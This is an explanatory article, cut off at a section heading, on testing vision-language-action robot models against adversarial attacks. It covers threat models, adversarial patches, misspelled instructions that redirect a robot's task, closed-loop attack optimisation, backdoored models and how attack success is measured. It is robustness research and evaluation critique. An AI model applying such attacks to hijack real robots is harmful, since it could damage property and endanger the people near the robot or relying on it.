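# Testing the adversarial robustness of robot control models when there are no earlier attacks to compare with

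## Robot control models, adversarial attacks and baselines

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. To test its adversarial robustness, researchers alter its input with a faint pattern of changed pixels, a printed sticker on the table or a few odd words in the instruction, and record how often the robot then fails. Researchers have attacked image classifiers this way for more than a decade, and by 2023 they had also automated attacks on chatbots. VLA models are newer, and the first researchers to design attacks for them had no earlier attacks on the same kind of system to compare with. They took attacks from the older fields, adapted them to run on robot models, and used them as baselines.

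### From picture to movement

*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open-source model of the same name, with seven billion parameters, trained on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations. Suppose its instruction is to put a black bowl on a plate. A fixed camera supplies one colour picture, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. Two image encoders divide the picture into small squares and turn each square into a list of numbers. A small network then converts those lists into the format that the language model Llama 2 uses for words. Llama 2 processes the picture and instruction as one sequence and, instead of text, produces seven tokens that stand for a movement.

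Three of the seven numbers give how far the gripper should move along the x, y and z axes, three give its rotation about those axes, and the last opens or closes it. The first six are changes from the current position. The Open X-Embodiment project, which pooled recordings from many different robots, put them all into this format of one camera, one instruction and seven numbers, according to the review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025).

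A language model can only output tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the developers had to convert continuous movements into tokens. For each of the seven dimensions, they took the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, which discards rare extreme movements, and divided it into 256 equal bins. They then overwrote the 256 least-used tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary with the bin numbers. If the scaled range for one axis runs from −1 to 1, each bin is a little under 0.008 wide, and bin 200 (counting from 0) decodes to a movement of about 0.57. This scheme, called the action tokeniser, formally makes OpenVLA a classifier that selects one of 256 classes for each of the seven dimensions at every step. A rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task, might last 200 steps and so contain 1,400 such selections.

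The robot carries out the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. OpenVLA keeps no memory of earlier pictures. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes that the model receives only the current image and the instruction at each step. An earlier error therefore affects the next prediction only by changing the scene. If the gripper has drifted left, it appears further left in the next picture, and the model may steer it back. OpenVLA's developers saw it recover from insecure grasps. But the drift may also carry the arm into positions that the training data never covered, where the next prediction is even worse. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists this accumulation of errors among the differences between robot models and chatbots.

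Not every VLA model chooses among bins. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, built a model that generates movements by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind many image generators. π0 takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and produces a block of 50 future actions in one go. The block starts out as pure random numbers. A part of the network called the action expert computes in which direction each number should change to come closer to a plausible movement, the block shifts a tenth of the way in that direction, and the computation repeats, ten times in all:

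A(τ + δ) = A(τ) + δ · v(A(τ), o)

Here A is the block of actions, o is everything the robot currently observes, v is the output of the action expert, τ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished movement), and δ is the step size of 0.1. In training, the network receives mixtures of a real movement A and noise ε, and has to recover the direction from one to the other. The update rule works only if that direction is A − ε, but the paper gives it as ε − A. Anyone building an attack from the formulas should watch for this sign error.

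Unlike OpenVLA, π0 has no action labels for an attack to push the model away from, so an attack written for classifiers needs a new objective before it can run. The robot also executes 16 or 25 actions of a block, half a second or more of movement, before the model processes another picture. One corrupted image therefore affects all of that movement, rather than a single small move as in OpenVLA. Because the starting block is random, two runs from an identical picture can differ even without an attack. Newer flow-based models vary this design. For example, *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) replaces the random start with the actions the robot has just carried out. Li and colleagues list another common design, in which a small added network outputs the continuous numbers directly.

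### What an attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. This definition means little unless we also specify what the attacker is allowed to do, since an attacker with no limits could paint the whole image black. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask for a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences for classifiers.

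Attacks are either untargeted, where any wrong output counts as success, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular wrong output. For example, an untargeted attack on a robot might make it drop a bowl somewhere, while a targeted attack might make it move left.

An attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a perturbation limit. The attacker must keep the distance D(x, x′) between the original image x and the altered image x′ at or below a number ε. The most common distance is the largest change to any single pixel. With ε set to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a pixel of value 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and the picture looks much the same to a person. For an adversarial patch, the limit is on area instead. The attacker may change the pixels in one small region by any amount but must leave the rest alone. This fits an attacker who can put a sticker in front of a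 camera but cannot edit the camera's output.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how the output would change with each pixel. A black-box attacker lacks this access and typically works from the model's outputs alone. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, as Carlini and colleagues point out, but a model that withstands black-box attackers may not withstand white-box ones. White-box access is a fairly natural assumption for OpenVLA because anyone can download its weights.

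The standard white-box attack on images is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a reference method. It repeats one small update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

L is a loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the same small amount α. If a pixel's total change then exceeds the limit ε, the projection Π reduces it to ε. With a single step of size ε, the method reduces to the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack. For OpenVLA, the obvious choices are the correct action token for y and the cross-entropy loss used to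 train the model for L.

PGD gained its standing through an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they concluded that an attack using only gradients was unlikely to do much better. They tested classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and the result may not hold for a robot acting over hundreds of steps.

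The method carries over to models that combine vision and language. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* contains a worked example with PaliGemma 2, the successor of the model on which Black and colleagues built π0. The picture shows a red traffic light, and the fixed question is whether to stop or go. At step 4 of the optimisation, the model's internal score was 13.1 for "stop" and 11.8 for "go"; by step 20, the scores were 5.6 and 13.7. The article also demonstrates an optimised patch and describes patches made this way as brittle, because a small change in position, lighting or camera noise can stop them working. The usual remedy is to move, rotate and re-light the patch at random during optimisation, so that it works on average over many conditions.

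Each of these choices changes how hard the attack is, so a success rate can be interpreted only alongside its threat model. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), success rates are not directly comparable across threat models or attack goals.

### LIBERO

Attack studies on VLA models commonly run in LIBERO, a simulated environment in which a robot arm handles household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023, *LIBERO*) originally designed its 130 tasks to study lifelong learning, in which a robot must learn new tasks without forgetting earlier ones. Attack researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each. In Spatial, the robot must pick the right one of two identical bowls by its location. Object changes the thing to pick up, and Goal keeps the scene fixed but changes what the robot should do. The tasks in Long, also called LIBERO-10, take several stages.

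The simulator counts an attempt as successful and ends it once all of the task's logical conditions hold, such as the bowl being on the plate. Such conditions don't cover whether the arm knocked a cup off the table on the way.

OpenVLA's developers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each suite and measured success rates of 84.7% on Spatial, 88.4% on Object, 79.2% on Goal and 53.7% on Long, in 1,500 trials per suite. Without an attack, the fine-tuned models therefore fail in 12% to 46% of trials, depending on the suite.

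### What a baseline is for

If OpenVLA fails in 90% of rollouts on Long under a new patch, that figure alone is not enough to judge how significant the result is.

The first baseline is a set of runs with no perturbation. The model fails in 46% of rollouts on Long without an attack, so the patch can account for at most 44 percentage points of the 90% failure rate. This control rules out the model's ordinary failures as the explanation, provided the experimenters run it on their own set-up, with the same time limit and image processing as the attack. These runs are easy to skip. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports unperturbed failure rates of 15.3%, 11.6%, 20.8% and 46.3% on the four suites, which match the published OpenVLA results to the decimal. The paper describes 500 rollouts per suite, which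 can only yield multiples of 0.2%, and 15.3% and 46.3% are not multiples of 0.2%. The figures therefore probably come from the earlier evaluation and not from fresh runs alongside the attacks. Any resulting error in the baseline is small compared with failure rates near 100%, but it could matter for weak perturbations.

A patch might also do harm simply because it is a bright, unfamiliar object in the picture, and perhaps any coloured square of that size would confuse the model. A random perturbation of the same size and in the same position tests this, and any further damage from the optimised patch is due to the optimisation. However, a model that withstands random noise may still be easy to attack. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, while an attacker who searches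 for the bad input may find it directly.

Suppose the new patch relies on an objective designed especially for robots, such as maximising the error in the arm's direction. Comparing it with an adapted attack, such as PGD with the ordinary classifier loss, shows whether that objective contributes anything. If the adapted attack does equally well, that is fairly solid evidence that the robot-specific objective was unnecessary, at least by that measure. If the new attack does better, the result is harder to interpret, because the old attack may have been adapted poorly. The people who adapted it had every reason to spend their effort on the new one. Carlini and colleagues warn, in a related setting, that existing attacks with default settings may work badly or fail against a defence for which nobody tuned them, and the same problem arises with a new kind of model.

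Comparing a new attack with an earlier one on the same kind of system removes much of that doubt. The earlier attack's designers have already adapted it to robots and had an interest in making it strong, and others can check a re-run against their published figures. Beating it under the same threat model shows that the new method improves on what robot attackers could already do, but nobody could make this comparison in 2024.

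### Two statements of the problem

Wang and colleagues released their study in 2024 and published it at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. They wrote that they "could not find a directly comparable baseline" for their attacks, so they used a patch of random noise and a classifier attack adapted from earlier work on adaptive attacks. They named the classifier attack UMA, and it pushes the predicted action label away from the correct one. They also had the unperturbed rates, so the only comparison missing was with an earlier attack on robots.

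The second statement is odder, because it appeared about a year after Wang and colleagues' attacks became public. In November 2025, Yan, Xie and colleagues presented VLA-Fool, a collection of attacks on the text, on the images and on the match between the two. Their paper, *When Alignment Fails*, reports that "no existing baselines directly align" with its setting. Yet their literature review covers Wang and colleagues' patches, a text attack on VLA models by Jones and colleagues, a patch attack that needs access only to the image encoder, and two studies of physical disturbances such as changed lighting. They had no predecessor that attacked text and images together, both with and without access to the model.

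Yan and colleagues settled on GCG and UADA as partial comparisons. GCG is a language-model attack that swaps text tokens, guided by gradients. UADA is Wang and colleagues' patch attack, which maximises the error in the robot's movement. Only GCG has a labelled row in Yan and colleagues' main results table. The table has no row for UADA or for unperturbed rollouts, so a reader who wants to compare the new image attacks with either has to use Wang and colleagues' figures, which come from 50 trials per task, whereas Yan and colleagues ran five.

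The two complaints therefore differ. In 2024 there were hardly any attacks to compare with; a year later there were several, each with its own threat model. Li and colleagues describe the literature in 2026 as fragmented across robot learning, adversarial machine learning, AI alignment and the safety of autonomous systems, with little exchange between these fields. More publications do not by themselves solve this, because a team that introduces a new kind of attack also introduces a new threat model. The more strictly it limits comparisons to attacks with similar threat models, the fewer earlier attacks it can use.

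## Why attacks on classifiers and chatbots do not carry over directly to robots

OpenVLA is formally a classifier, so an attack written for image classifiers runs on it with hardly any changes, but the attack may not achieve what someone attacking a robot wants. A classifier gives one answer to one picture, and a chatbot's reply is itself the outcome. A robot's output moves an arm, the movement changes the next picture, and the outcome is where the objects end up. Anyone adapting an older attack may therefore have to replace its loss, the data used to optimise it, its target or its test of success.

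### A wrong label may be a tiny movement

Suppose the correct token is bin 200 and an attack shifts the model's choice to bin 201. By a classifier's standards the attack has succeeded, because the output is wrong. But the arm's movement changes by only one bin width, about 0.0078 on the scale from −1 to 1, which is less than one per cent of the largest movement possible in a step. A shift to bin 0 would change the movement by 1.56 and reverse its direction. Wang and colleagues make the same point about neighbouring bins, but give the width as 0.007.

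The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the same for both errors. It equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct bin. If the correct bin is 200 and an attack lowers p to 0.01, the loss is 4.6 whether the other 0.99 goes to bin 201 or to bin 0. UMA, the adapted classifier attack, raises this loss. The goal that Yan and colleagues set for their attacks, "any incorrect action", also doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. The errors may still be large in practice, since the probability that leaves bin 200 may well move to distant bins. But in the trajectories that Wang and colleagues plot, UMA produced smaller deviations than their own attack, UADA.

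The loss must be changed to depend on distance. UADA first finds which end of the range is farther from the correct movement, which is the bottom if the correct bin is 200. It then places the bins on a scale from 1/256 to 1, computes the average position weighted by the model's probabilities, and minimises the squared distance between this average and the far end. With 0.99 of the probability on bin 201, the squared distance is about 0.62. With 0.99 on bin 0, it is below 0.0001, so minimising the loss now favours the large error.

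The probability-weighted average of the bins can change without changing the robot's movement, because the robot executes the most probable bin. If bin 200 keeps 30% of the probability and the rest spreads thinly over the bins below it, the average falls by about a third, but the arm moves exactly as before. The gripper is a special case because it is either open or closed, so a label error there either changes nothing or makes the robot drop the bowl.

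### Errors that feed back

A one-bin error in the same direction at all 200 steps of a rollout would add up to 1.56, or about one and a half full-sized movements, if nothing corrected or amplified it, but in a robot something usually does. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the accumulated error. The paper studies altered instructions, but the mathematics applies equally to altered images.

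The bound compares two runs from the same starting state. In one, the robot follows a reference controller, which is any rule that assigns an action to each state. In the other, it runs under attack.

- sₖ and rₖ are the states of the attacked run and the reference run when the model processes its k-th picture, counting from 0. K is the number of pictures in the rollout.
- a(s) and c(s) are the actions that the attacked model and the reference controller output in state s.
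- dₖ = ‖sₖ − rₖ‖ is the distance between the two runs.
- eₖ = ‖a(sₖ) − c(sₖ)‖ is the action error, measured in the state that the attacked robot has actually reached.
- L₁ and L₂ limit how strongly the next state depends on the current state and on the action. If two states differ by x and two actions by y, the resulting states differ by at most L₁x + L₂y.
- L₃ limits how strongly the reference controller's action changes with the state.
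- g = L₁ + L₂L₃ is the growth factor.

(The paper writes δ, ε and α for d, e and g.) By the definition of L₁ and L₂,

dₖ₊₁ ≤ L₁dₖ + L₂‖a(sₖ) − c(rₖ)‖

Adding and subtracting c(sₖ) splits the last term into the action error and the controller's own reaction to being in a different state:

‖a(sₖ) − c(rₖ)‖ ≤ ‖a(sₖ) − c(sₖ)‖ + ‖c(sₖ) − c(rₖ)‖ ≤ eₖ + L₃dₖ

Together these give dₖ₊₁ ≤ g·dₖ + L₂eₖ. Both runs start from the same state, so d₀ = 0, and applying the inequality K times yields the tracking bound:

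d(K) ≤ L₂ · [ g^(K−1)·e₀ + g^(K−2)·e₁ + … + e(K−1) ]

If L₂ = 1 and the error is e at each of 50 steps, the bound is 50e when g = 1 and e(1.05⁵⁰ − 1)/0.05, or about 209e, when g = 1.05. For one-bin errors, these bounds are 0.39 and 1.64. At g = 1.05, an error at the first step counts almost 11 times as much as an equal error at the last. When g is below 1, the effect of each error shrinks over time, and at g = 0.95 the total can never exceed 20e.

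This is an upper bound, and errors may accumulate far less. For example, if an arm moves along a line and each action adds to its position, then L₁ = L₂ = 1. If the controller moves the arm 5% of the way back to its goal at each step, then L₃ = 0.05 and g = 1.05, and the bound on the deviation after 50 steps is 209e. The actual deviation reaches only 18.5e, because it shrinks by 5% at each step before the next error is added. A controller that moves the arm 5% further from the goal at each step has the same g, and its deviation does reach 209e. The bound depends on how strongly the controller reacts but not on the direction, so it is the same for a robot that corrects its errors and one that amplifies them.

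The assumptions also hold only locally, if at all, as Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge. When a gripper touches an object, a small difference in position can determine whether the grasp succeeds, and in a model with binned actions, a tiny change in the image can change which action token the model outputs.

In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) show that the effects of an attack can persist through the control loop after the attack ends, and that the harm depends on more than the average size of the errors. They used an adversarial patch to attack OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs eight actions at a time. They removed the patch five blocks of actions (two seconds) after it first had a measurable effect, and the model continued with clean images. Only 36.2% of the attacked runs on LIBERO-Long completed the task. When they instead added random errors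 of the same average size to the unattacked model's actions, 89.9% of runs completed it, or 87.0% when the random error kept one direction throughout. The comparison covers 69 matched episodes. It equalises only the average error across all action dimensions, so the patch may have done more harm because its errors fell on dimensions that mattered more, such as the gripper. Wu and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

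The success test for an adapted attack therefore has to be a complete rollout, because an error rate over single predictions does not measure what happens in the control loop. The loss may also need to give more weight to early steps, as Puthumanaillam and colleagues do in their search for harmful instructions.

### Pictures that the attack itself brings about

A robot's actions affect what its camera sees next, whereas changing one photograph in a classifier's test set has no effect on the others. Suppose an attacker optimises a patch on recorded demonstrations in which the gripper descends onto a bowl. In the real run, the patch makes the arm move left at the first step. By step 20, the camera shows the gripper hovering over bare table. No such image appears in the recordings, so the attacker doesn't know what effect the patch has there.

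Researchers in robot learning have long known this problem. In imitation learning, a learner trains on states that an expert visited, then has to act in states that its own actions lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a learner that errs with probability p on the expert's states can make as many as T²p mistakes over T steps, because one mistake may lead to unfamiliar states in which it keeps making them. With p = 1% and T = 50, that is up to 25 mistakes, compared with an expected 0.5 if the learner's error rate is 1% on the states it visits itself. The T²p figure is a worst case, but some problems reach it. The effect of each mistake depends on whether the expert could still recover from it within a few steps.

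Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), works in rounds. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations. In each later round, the learner acts by itself, the expert labels every state the learner visited with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner retrains on all the data so far.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues apply this to attacks. The robot model stays frozen, and the altered instruction takes the learner's place. The expert is the same model, given the instruction the attacker really wants it to follow, such as "put the bowl on the plate". They run a candidate instruction, collect the resulting images, record what the expert would do in each one, and add these examples to the data used to score the next candidates. In one comparison, leaving out this aggregation lowered the attack's success rate from 95.1% to 79.3%.

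*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with images. In one scene, three perturbations optimised on recordings matched the attacker's desired actions on those recordings more closely than the perturbation from the paper's own method, TRACO. Only TRACO's perturbation succeeded when the robot ran. One scene is weak evidence, but the paper also reports a controlled comparison on a flow-matching model. With fixed recordings, a faint perturbation of the whole image made the robot complete the attacker's task in 35.2% of rollouts on layouts not used to build the attack. Refreshing the data with states reached under attack raised this to 54.8%.

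The parallel with DAgger is limited, however. When Ye and colleagues kept the data from all earlier rounds, as DAgger does, success on those layouts was only 30.0%. They suggest that earlier perturbations led to states that the current one no longer reaches. A single faint pattern may also be less able than a whole network to fit old and new states together, which could explain why old data helped DAgger's learners but hurt the attack. The full method also did slightly worse than the attack based on recordings when patches were used on one of the five models.

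So the data must come at least partly from rollouts under attack. The attacker therefore needs a simulator or a robot to practise on, which is a stronger assumption than having a folder of recordings. Using rollouts does not necessarily take more computing time. For the whole-image attack on the flow-matching model, TRACO took about 89 minutes per task and the recording-based attack took 396, each with its own settings.

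An untargeted attack has a related difficulty, since a recording contains no correct action for a state that nobody recorded. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an attack that repaints an object in the scene, addresses this in its measurements by running the model twice at every step, once on the attacked picture and once on a clean picture of the same state. The robot executes only the prediction from the attacked picture, and the prediction from the clean picture is used as the correct action.

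### Objectives that assume a particular action format

UADA's average only makes sense if the tokens are in order, with bin 201 standing for a slightly larger movement than bin 200. The model π0-fast uses a tokeniser called FAST, which compresses a whole block of actions into a short string of tokens. A single token therefore does not stand for one axis at one moment, and a higher token number does not mean a larger movement. UPA, the attack of Wang and colleagues on the direction of movement, combines the angle between the correct and the attacked movement with the distance between them, and it also requires three numbers that represent x, y and z.

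*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on three robot models, therefore tests UADA and UPA only on the two models with binned actions, not on π0-fast. It could test TMA on all three because TMA needs only a target sequence of tokens and the ordinary cross-entropy loss. TMA, the objective closest to a classifier attack, was thus easier to carry over than UADA and UPA, which Wang and colleagues had designed around robot movement.

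For flow-matching models, which have no action tokens, even TMA needs a new loss. Dai and colleagues show how to write one goal, "move up", for both kinds of model. For OpenVLA, they convert the largest upward movement into its token and raise that token's probability. For the flow-matching model π0.5, they take a recorded block of actions and set the vertical movement to +1 at every step. They mix this altered block A′ with random noise ε,

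x = tε + (1 − t)A′

and change the object's texture until the network's output for the vertical axis comes close to ε − A′. Time t runs from the finished movement at 0 to pure noise at 1 here, the reverse of the π0 formula given earlier, so the sign is correct.

For example, one entry of the block might have a recorded vertical movement of 0.2, a noise value of 0.4 and t = 0.5. The attacker replaces 0.2 with 1, which makes the mixture 0.7 and the desired output 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. If the network outputs −0.6 from there on, the entry moves from 0.7 to 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1, the full upward movement.

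Attackers can avoid rewriting the loss for each model. For an attacker without access to the model's internals, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of attacks with disguised patches, decodes the tokens into a continuous action and computes the squared error on that. This works for any tokeniser, but the attacker no longer has gradients to follow. Attackers can also disturb the network's internal image features and ignore the actions. *RefCloth* (2026), which optimises patterned tablecloths, cites the spread of continuous action formats as a reason for attacks that do not depend on them. Dai and colleagues object that shifting features in an arbitrary direction does not specify what the attacker wants the robot to do.

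The empty entries for π0-fast are therefore not evidence that the model resists such attacks. UADA might run on it with a different way of computing the distance. Rewriting an attack's loss for a flow-matching model also makes results harder to compare. If the attack does worse on that model than on OpenVLA, the model may be more robust, or the new loss may be less effective than the old one.

### From particular words to a final state

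GCG, a token-swapping attack on language models, was designed to make a chatbot begin its answer with chosen words. Once those words appear, the attacker has most of what they wanted. Jones and colleagues adapted GCG to OpenVLA by targeting action tokens instead of words. They could make the model output a chosen movement and keep outputting it over many steps.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues argue that making a robot output a chosen token is still some way from controlling what it accomplishes. To put a bowl on a plate, the arm has to approach the bowl, grasp it, lift it, carry it to the plate, line it up and let go. A robot made to output the token for "move left" at every step does none of this. Many different movement sequences would leave the bowl on the plate, so requiring one exact sequence would reject attacks that work.

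They therefore define success by the final state. In their example, the user's instruction is to put the bowl on the stove, and the altered version misspells the last word as "staove". The attack succeeds only if the bowl ends up on the plate instead of the stove, and the altered text still reads as the original command and does not mention the plate. They also test each scene beforehand to confirm that the model can carry out both tasks when explicitly told to. Without that check, an attack could fail just because the robot is poor at putting the bowl on the plate.

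The tracking bound connects this test to the individual actions. Suppose the reference controller carries out the attacker's task and leaves the bowl 6 cm inside the edge of the area that counts as "on the plate". An attack whose run ends less than 6 cm from the reference run is then certain to succeed. If action errors translate one to one into position errors, a 50-step run allows an error of 1.2 mm per step when g = 1, but only 0.29 mm when g = 1.05. Errors this small are enough to guarantee success, but an attack may also succeed with much larger ones if the model corrects some of them along the way.

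A final-state target also affects the loss. Averaging the error over all steps treats the stages of a task as interchangeable, but Ye and colleagues point out that a perfect placing movement is useless if the grasp failed. TRACO compares the gripper's path with that of a successful run, finds the last checkpoint the gripper reached while staying within 4 cm of that path, and concentrates the optimisation there while retaining the earlier steps. In the whole-image experiment above, this raised success on new layouts from 54.8% to 79.6%, a larger gain than from refreshing the data. For patches, the gain was less than five percentage points.

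The adapted attack therefore needs a new target and a new test of success, which depends on the attacker's goal. Li, Zhao and colleagues use three tests in AttackVLA: whether the robot fails its task, whether the arm stays still throughout, and whether the robot carries out a sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. An attack that freezes the arm would pass the first two tests, since the robot also fails its task, while one that makes the arm flail would pass only the first.

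## How the success of an attack is counted

Researchers who attack VLA models use at least five measures of success, and some of these measures share a name. For example, OpenVLA fails in 48.4% of rollouts on LIBERO-Long when a patch of random noise is in the picture. One common formula gives this patch an attack success rate of 48.4%, while another gives about 4%.

### Counting rollouts

The simplest measure is the failure rate:

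FR = 1 − SR

SR is the success rate, the share of rollouts in which the robot completes its task within the time limit. Wang and colleagues use this name for the failure rate. In AttackVLA, Li and colleagues call the failure rate the untargeted attack success rate, although it includes rollouts that would have failed without the attack. They acknowledge this problem and leave a better measure to future work. The problem is serious for weak models. Li and colleagues also trained copies of SpatialVLA to misbehave when a hidden trigger appears, and these copies failed in 77% to 86% of LIBERO-10 rollouts without the trigger, so a sticker with no effect would have an untargeted attack success rate of about 80% against them.

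The failure rate also depends on the time limit. Wang and colleagues set it to the length of the longest demonstration in each suite's training data, so a patch can cause a failure just by slowing the robot down. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), an evaluation of robot policies by the Toyota Research Institute, shows that the time limit can affect measured success even without an attack. Robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers cut the real runs off at the simulator's time limit.

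Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, a study of patch attacks on flow-matching models, use the relative attack success rate, so that an attack gets no credit for ordinary failures:

relative rate = (SR₀ − SR₁) / SR₀

Here SR₀ is the success rate without the attack and SR₁ the rate with it. On LIBERO-Long, OpenVLA fails 46.3% of the time without a patch, so SR₀ is 53.7%. With the random patch, SR₁ is 51.6%. The relative rate is therefore (53.7 − 51.6) / 53.7, or 3.9%. Both measures reach 100% when the robot fails every time. They differ most when the perturbation is weak and the model often fails anyway, which is usually the case with random noise.

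Tae and Lee describe the relative rate as the fraction of originally solvable tasks that the attack breaks, but this is true only if the attack never turns a failure into a success. Suppose a robot starts from the same 100 positions with and without a patch, and succeeds in 54 attempts without it. The patch breaks 12 of those successes and turns 4 of the 46 failures into successes. It has broken 12/54, or 22%, of the original successes, but the relative rate is (12 − 4)/54, or 15%. The relative rate can also be negative. One of Tae and Lee's patches, optimised for π0 and tested on π0.5, scored −2.2% on Long, which corresponds to 93 successes in 100 rollouts with the patch and 91 without.

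To account for ordinary failures in their trials on a physical robot, Wang and colleagues left out the cases that the unattacked model could not complete. The resulting 43% failure rate is therefore closer in kind to a relative rate than to the failure rates from their simulations. However, this removes only some of the ordinary failures, because a robot that completed a task once may fail at the next attempt even with no patch in view.

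Li and colleagues use a different measure for attacks meant to paralyse the robot:

static rate = rollouts in which the arm stays still throughout / all rollouts

A flailing arm does not count toward the static rate, so ranking static rates against failure rates in one table is meaningless. The static rate also needs a control condition with no attack. In the Toyota evaluation, one fine-tuned policy that was not under attack left the arm in its starting pose throughout 89 of 200 simulated rollouts.

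For attackers who want a particular outcome, the measure is

targeted rate = rollouts that end in the attacker's chosen state / all rollouts

Puthumanaillam and colleagues judge an attack's success by the final state. Li and colleagues apply a stricter test to their backdoored models, which must reproduce a predefined sequence of actions exactly.

### Measuring the actions

All four rates depend on what happens over a whole rollout. Wang and colleagues also wanted a measure of how far a patch shifts the individual movements, and introduced the normalised action discrepancy:

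NAD = (1/I) · Σᵢ |aᵢ − rᵢ| / max(|rᵢ − minᵢ|, |rᵢ − maxᵢ|)

The sum runs over the I action dimensions under study. For each one, aᵢ is the model's output under attack, rᵢ is a reference action, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of the allowed range. The denominator is the largest possible error from that reference, so equal physical errors can receive different scores. If the range is −1 to 1, the reference is 0.57 and the attacked model outputs 0.26, the error is 0.31 out of a possible 1.57, or 20%. If the reference is 0, the largest possible error is 1, so the same error of 0.31 counts as 31%.

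NAD has two versions, which use different reference actions. Wang and colleagues use the action that a human demonstrator recorded for the same image as the reference. But even an unperturbed model doesn't copy the demonstrator perfectly, so this NAD includes the model's ordinary error. They don't report NAD for the unperturbed model or for random noise, so readers have no baseline for comparison.

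Tae and Lee measure NAD during rollouts, so their reference is the action that the unperturbed model outputs for the same observation, as in Dai and colleagues' *UniTexture*. This removes the model's ordinary error from the score. But if the attack has already driven the arm somewhere unfamiliar, the unperturbed prediction may be useless as a reference. With a flow-matching model, part of the score may also be sampling noise, unless both predictions start from the same random numbers. In Tae and Lee's experiments on π0, an unoptimised random patch had an average NAD of 3.6%, while their own attack had 8.5% and made nearly every task fail. UPA, Wang and colleagues' attack on the direction of movement, had an NAD of 14.5% on OpenVLA. This doesn't show that UPA is stronger, because the reference, the model and the images were all different.

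### Large errors that do little and small errors that ruin the task

If the arm should move 0.1 along the x-axis at each step but a patch holds that output at 0, the NAD for this dimension is 0.1/1.1, or 9%, yet the arm never reaches an object that lies in that direction. If the patch instead makes the gripper rotate by 0.5 when it should not rotate, the NAD for that dimension is 50%, but the robot may still pick up a round bowl. If the gripper command is wrong at every step and the other six outputs are correct, the NAD over all seven dimensions is only 14%, but the robot cannot hold anything.

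Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. With TMA, their targeted attack, they optimised patches to force one output at a time to 0. They optimised these patches on the model for LIBERO-Long and tested them on all four suites. The failure rates, in per cent, were:

| Output forced to 0 | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no patch) | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 |
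| Movement along x | 100 | 97.8 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Movement along y | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Movement along z | 100 | 97.2 | 100 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Rotation about x | 94.0 | 37.4 | 51.2 | 87.6 | 67.6 |
| Rotation about y | 100 | 92.6 | 100 | 100 | 98.2 |
| Rotation about z | 100 | 80.0 | 92.6 | 100 | 93.2 |
| Gripper | 99.2 | 86.6 | 67.2 | 96.4 | 87.4 |

The results for rotation about x stand out. Wang and colleagues explain that many tasks do not need this rotation, so suppressing it does little harm. This is plausible for Object and Goal but hard to reconcile with Spatial, where every task involves picking up a bowl and the robot failed 94% of the time. If a bowl can be grasped without rotating about x, something else must have caused those failures. The patch may have disturbed the other six outputs, since the attack's loss includes only the chosen one. The patch may also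 have worked less well on Object and Goal because it came from another suite's model. A cleaner experiment would overwrite the output with 0 in software, without a patch.

Larger commanded movements did not cause more failures. When Wang and colleagues forced movement along x to 1.0 or −1.0, the ends of the range, the average failure rates were 78.4% and 74.2%, compared with 99.5% for a target of 0. This may be partly because the patches missed the extreme targets by more, 0.11 to 0.13 on average compared with 0.05 to 0.07 for targets of ±0.5. Still, an attack that stops the arm from moving along one axis seems to be very effective, yet it scores low on NAD whenever the correct movements are small.

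NAD and the failure rate can also come from different experiments. UPA patches optimised on real-world recordings had an NAD of 26.9%, almost twice that of patches optimised on simulated ones, but caused fewer failures in LIBERO, 70.7% compared with 89.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher NAD to the greater variety of the real-world images.

### Ten, a hundred or five hundred rollouts

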